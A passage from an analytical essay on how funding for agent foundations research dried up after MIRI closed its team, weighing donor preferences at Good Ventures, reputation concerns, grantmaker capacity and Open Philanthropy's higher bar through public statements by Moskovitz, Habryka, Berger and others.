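The total is just under 5% of the round and slightly less than MIRI's entire spending in 2016. The count is rough because SFF published no descriptions of the projects, and the table leaves out organisations that support some agent foundations alongside other work. But it suggests that by 2025 theory outside MIRI was getting a fair amount of money, spread over small, separate projects that no institute backed.

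MIRI has not reversed its decision. When it raised funds in December 2025, it said that technical research had been its main focus only until about 2022, and that it still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research. The employee who talked about ownership also gave his personal view of MIRI's past projects. He called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", with many ideas that later discussions of agency built on, and said the big research push that failed around 2020 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He was defending MIRI's record to potential donors, but his view is still hard to reconcile with the idea that MIRI closed the team for poor work.

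AFFINE has meanwhile turned to training. In 2026 it held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty participants, with Demski, Kosoy and Ngo among the mentors. In their retrospective, *AFFINE* (2026), the organisers criticise what funders reward in much the same way as Wentworth, and add that most training programmes expect results within months. The seminar deliberately discouraged output, and participants spent much of their time explaining things to each other at whiteboards. A month later, they rated how strongly they would recommend it at an average of 9.1 out of 10. The organisers admit that they cannot measure whether the seminar achieved their main aim of freeing people to think about the whole problem, and the evidence they give would do little to persuade a sceptical funder.

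The retrospective also contains a partial answer to MIRI's worry about time. Demski reported that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 had passed some sort of tipping point for him, so that he could just keep making progress. If theorists now work faster, the theory needs fewer years than it did in 2024. The organisers add that AI systems are improving fastest on well-defined problems, and expect people who can find the right questions to become the bottleneck. But Manheim's objection that such systems also speed up AI development still applies, and Demski's remark is only one researcher's impression.

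The organisers planned a second seminar for January 2027 and hoped eventually to build a hub to support several research organisations. They posted a request, *AFFINE event prep*, on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to fund, asking for enough to pay the core team the minimum wage for two months.

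## Donor preferences, reputation and grantmaker capacity as rival causes

A theorist who applied for money after leaving MIRI could fail to get a grant for reasons unrelated to when AI will arrive, what the theory has achieved or whether it fits neural networks. The donor might not want to be associated with the people involved, or the grantmaker's staff might not have time to judge the application. The evidence for some of these causes is unusually direct because the donor himself discussed them in public.

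### Good Ventures steps back

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which it did not list, and would not, by default, enter new ones soon. The cuts came to less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures paid out $575 million in 2023 on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, and 5% of that is about $29 million, more than six times what MIRI received from Open Philanthropy in its best year.

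Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that they wanted fewer strategies, and ones they believed in more. It told the grantees that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work", and admitted that it was probably passing up significant opportunities. It also said that it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff. This is an awkward admission for a foundation that relies on expert advisers, so it is probably true.

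Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, passed on the news and apologised to the affected grantees in a forum post of 14 June (Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*). He added that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention. He gave the question of whether digital minds could matter morally as an example of a subject that the staff had wanted to explore but the donors would not fund. So a grant now had to be worth the donors' attention as well as their money. Unusual subjects take more attention than familiar ones, and agent foundations is among the most unusual subjects in AI safety research.

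Berger also wrote in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy had spent years looking for enough good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets, and that in 2024 Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted. A doubtful grant displaces little while a foundation is short of its target, but near the target it takes money from another grant. Open Philanthropy would therefore have found a grant like its 2016 "participation grant" to MIRI harder to justify in 2024, even if its opinion of MIRI had not changed.

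### Two entries on Todd's list

Six months later, Todd listed the kinds of work he thought Good Ventures was leaving to others, stressing that the categories were his own. He listed MIRI and agent foundations separately.

Todd says Good Ventures had stopped funding the rationality community, a loose network that grew up around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. He includes MIRI in this community, along with LessWrong itself, Lightcone, which runs the site, and CFAR and SPARC, which teach reasoning. He lists the community alongside Republican-leaning think tanks, work on digital sentience and outreach to high schools. Most of agent foundations appears further down, with the work that fell below Open Philanthropy's bar "for whatever reason".

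The entry for MIRI describes a donor's preference, while the entry for the theory describes a judgement of merit. When a donor refuses to fund a community, other donors learn nothing about the quality of its research, and better results will not bring the money back. If expert staff decide that the research is not worth its cost, other donors should take that as a warning, but better results or a better argument could change the staff's minds. The timelines, progress and applicability explanations can apply only to a judgement of merit. Todd's "for whatever reason" could cover all three, so his list does not help to choose between them.

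The entries overlap for anyone who worked on theory at MIRI, and most people in this small field have ties to the rationality community.

Todd guessed that groups in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did in the latest SFF round. As in the earlier invented example, a bar that much higher can be enough by itself to prevent a grant. The round gave out over $19 million, above its initial target of $5 million to $15 million, and still left funding gaps.

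### Habryka's charge

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued later in 2024 that the announcement misled people. He said Good Ventures had gone beyond leaving some subjects and had ruled out groups associated with certain ideas or communities, so an organisation that did one disfavoured thing could lose its funding for everything else. He called this a blacklist, with occasional exceptions where the disfavoured work was a small part of what a group did, and said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed the description to him.

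Habryka thought the motive was reputation. In his view, applicants had to seem unlikely to say anything strange or controversial, or to strain Moskovitz's relationships. He thought Open Philanthropy could not state this rule because doing so would also be embarrassing, so applicants had to guess it. He named Garrabrant and Demski among the people who could no longer get funding for the work they thought most important, and said he would be very surprised if Wentworth could.

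Habryka said all this was speculation about behaviour that people have reasons to disguise, and that he was more likely than usual to be wrong on details, though he was confident of the broad trend. He also had a stake in the matter, since Open Philanthropy had cut its support for everything Lightcone did except LessWrong. In the same discussion he accepted that Carl Shulman, a researcher he ranked with the field's founders, could probably still get a grant.

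Habryka's examples are also weaker evidence about theorists than about Lightcone. Open Philanthropy had doubted the value of MIRI's theory since 2016, so if Garrabrant had applied in 2024, it could have turned him down on merit alone. Habryka also seems to have been predicting that theorists' applications would fail, not reporting actual rejections.

Others in the discussion offered more mundane explanations. One said that many early AI safety researchers no longer needed grants because they worked at AI companies or in government. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had only two technical grantmakers and funded a few groups and some scattered academics. On this view, it funded very little technical research of any kind, rather than specifically excluding the early researchers. Habryka agreed that people often overlook this.

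### What Moskovitz and the staff replied

Replying to critics under Berger's post, Moskovitz wrote that "PR risk" was too narrow a name for his concern. For years his money had felt almost infinite, and he and his advisers had assumed that their other resources were too, but energy, attention, calm and political influence were all scarcer than capital. He had cut funding where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high. For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being persuaded to put it ahead of the welfare of chickens or pigs, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over.

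Moskovitz was blunter about the rationality community. Rationalists try to judge each of a person's opinions separately, a habit they call decoupling, and he thought this made room for people with fringe views. He wrote that he could not choose the community's norms, but "I can control whether I fuel it." Habryka replied that rationalists are very selective about whom they respect. Moskovitz also said that he had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust anyone by default, including Open Philanthropy. Since he could not get to know every grantee, he had set broad limits on what he would fund. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", he wrote, even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

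This is close to a donor saying that merit did not decide the funding. Someone who hopes to do as much good as possible with each dollar would be uncomfortable writing that, so it deserves a lot of weight. Moskovitz was less clear about his own reputation. He first called Habryka's guess about it basically right and added that the wider movement was harmed too, then took the comment back because he thought readers had misunderstood it. His remarks also concern a community rather than a kind of research, and it was Todd and Habryka who placed MIRI in that community.

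In a more general reply late in 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, said that most of the guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy declined a grant were wrong. Often the staff thought the work was good but were not the right team to fund it, or had other priorities that quarter. He added that they advised more than 20 other donors and in the past year had helped direct tens of millions of dollars of those donors' money, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had just stopped funding. If so, the staff still thought well of some groups that Good Ventures had dropped, which fits Todd's distinction between preference and merit.

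Habryka thought these other donors hardly mattered, saying that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied the figure, and they did not settle the matter. Habryka also complained that Good Ventures would not pay for policy work even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser confirmed that it had declined some kinds of conservative advocacy but called the claim far too broad. The same may be true of the rest of Habryka's charge, which seems right that the donor had a preference but less reliable about how far it went.

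Both Moskovitz and Habryka wanted more large donors, and Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for the shortage. He had been building Lightspeed Grants, a system through which donors other than Jaan Tallinn could make grants, and he stopped partly because Open Philanthropy would not help pay for it. He conceded that leaving that cost to Tallinn was not a crazy decision. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of the responsibility. As a result, theorists still had almost nowhere to apply except SFF and the LTFF.

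### Too few people to judge the work

Cotra began making technical AI safety grants in November 2022 and for most of a year was the only person at Open Philanthropy focused on them. Her first colleague joined in 2023, when the biosecurity and AI governance teams had five people each and the capacity-building team had eight. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022 and that she had already recommended a similar sum in 2023. She thought the total could easily double with more staff.

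This was still a problem when Peter Favaloro was setting up a second technical team, shortly before the broad call for proposals of February 2025. Favaloro said that technical grantmaking had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity", which depended on hiring people with the right skills. He also said that when Open Philanthropy looked for what it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding, so even the best-documented complaint about capacity includes a judgement about the quality of projects.

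A shortage of grantmaking staff does more harm to research that takes longer to assess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grantmaker can give $500,000 to either theory or experiments. The theory grant does 50% more good per dollar but takes 100 hours to assess, because so few people can judge it, while a grant for experiments takes 20 hours. She should choose theory if money is scarce, but experiments if her time is scarce, because in 100 hours she can assess five experimental grants and do more than three times as much good. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, which led to a $500,000 grant, occupied at least a dozen people. Agent foundations could lose funding in this way even if no grantmaker thought it was a bad idea.

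### The higher bar of 2022 and 2023

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 hurt speculative projects of every kind, and Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments for the long-term future while it set a new bar for grants. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* describes the process. Staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made, and sorted them into tiers. They then calculated how much they could spend each year for the money to last 20 to 50 years. With real investment returns of 5%, that is between 5.5% and 8% of the starting capital a year.

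Open Philanthropy decided to fund anything as good as its fourth tier. About 40% of its recent grantmaking, by dollars, would have met that bar. It would fund the fifth tier only under certain conditions, and including that tier raised the share to about 70%. Karnofsky offered 55% as a reasonable single estimate. He did not think the remaining 45% had been bad grants, and he expected total spending on the long-term future to stay level or rise. He also expected to end more grants than usual.

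One condition for the fifth tier was that a grant should not take much time to investigate. Under this condition, the higher bar and the shortage of staff together count against theory that is hard to assess. MIRI's last grant, from February 2020, was too old to be in the ranking, so the staff did not have to assign it a tier.

### What the dates allow

| Cause | When it took hold | Lapse of MIRI's grant, early 2022 | Theorists' search for money, from mid-2024 |
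|---|---|---|---|
| Few technical grantmakers | Unclear, but before November 2022 | Possible | Likely to have hurt |
| Higher bar at Open Philanthropy | November 2022 to January 2023 | Too late | Likely to have hurt |
| Moskovitz's concern about association | Mid-2023 or early 2024, on Habryka's dating | Too late, unless it began earlier | Likely to have hurt people linked to MIRI |
| Good Ventures' withdrawal | June 2024 | Too late | Likely to have hurt people linked to MIRI |

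Only the shortage of grantmakers could have contributed to the lapse, and the evidence for it is weak. It is unclear who would have handled a renewal for MIRI after Dewey and before Cotra. But someone was running the call for deep learning projects that closed in January 2022, and the capacity-building team, which had inherited part of the old committee's work, was the largest of the teams Cotra compared.

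The date for Moskovitz's concern comes from *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), a summary of a podcast interview with Habryka. Habryka has reason to date the change carefully, because he complains that Open Philanthropy used to be better. He also said that as late as 2022 it had funded almost everyone on his list, directly or indirectly.

The concern could be older. Moskovitz wrote that he had deferred to others for a long time until it became too much, and Open Philanthropy worried in 2016 that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. But as long as Moskovitz deferred, his unease did not stop grants. According to Habryka, Good Ventures had almost never rejected a recommendation in those years, and staff had told him until 2023 that it would be very strange for Open Philanthropy to turn down a grant that most of them rated well above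 average. Muehlhauser disputed this, saying that staff often disagreed and never decided by majority vote. Even on his account, staff would have made the 2022 decision, so donor preference is unlikely to explain the lapse.

These causes also can't explain much of MIRI's decision to close its team, since by 2024 it had no known Open Philanthropy grant left to lose. They matter more for what happened to the theorists afterwards. Berger's post appeared in the same month that the team left MIRI, so Demski and his colleagues began looking for money just as the largest donor was withdrawing from the community they came from. If Todd is right about the funding bar, though, most of their work would have failed on merit as well. SFF's 2025 recommendations for theorists suggest that other informed people rated the work more highly, although MIRI's leaders sat on SFF's panel.

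Good Ventures has since relaxed some of its limits. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that the foundation would again consider work on digital minds, more kinds of conservative AI policy and a few smaller areas, most of them case by case. It did not mention the rationality community or agent foundations. A few months later, Moskovitz made his $10 million gift to MIRI, so by then a link to the rationality community was not enough to rule out his support. MIRI no longer employed the theorists when he made the gift.
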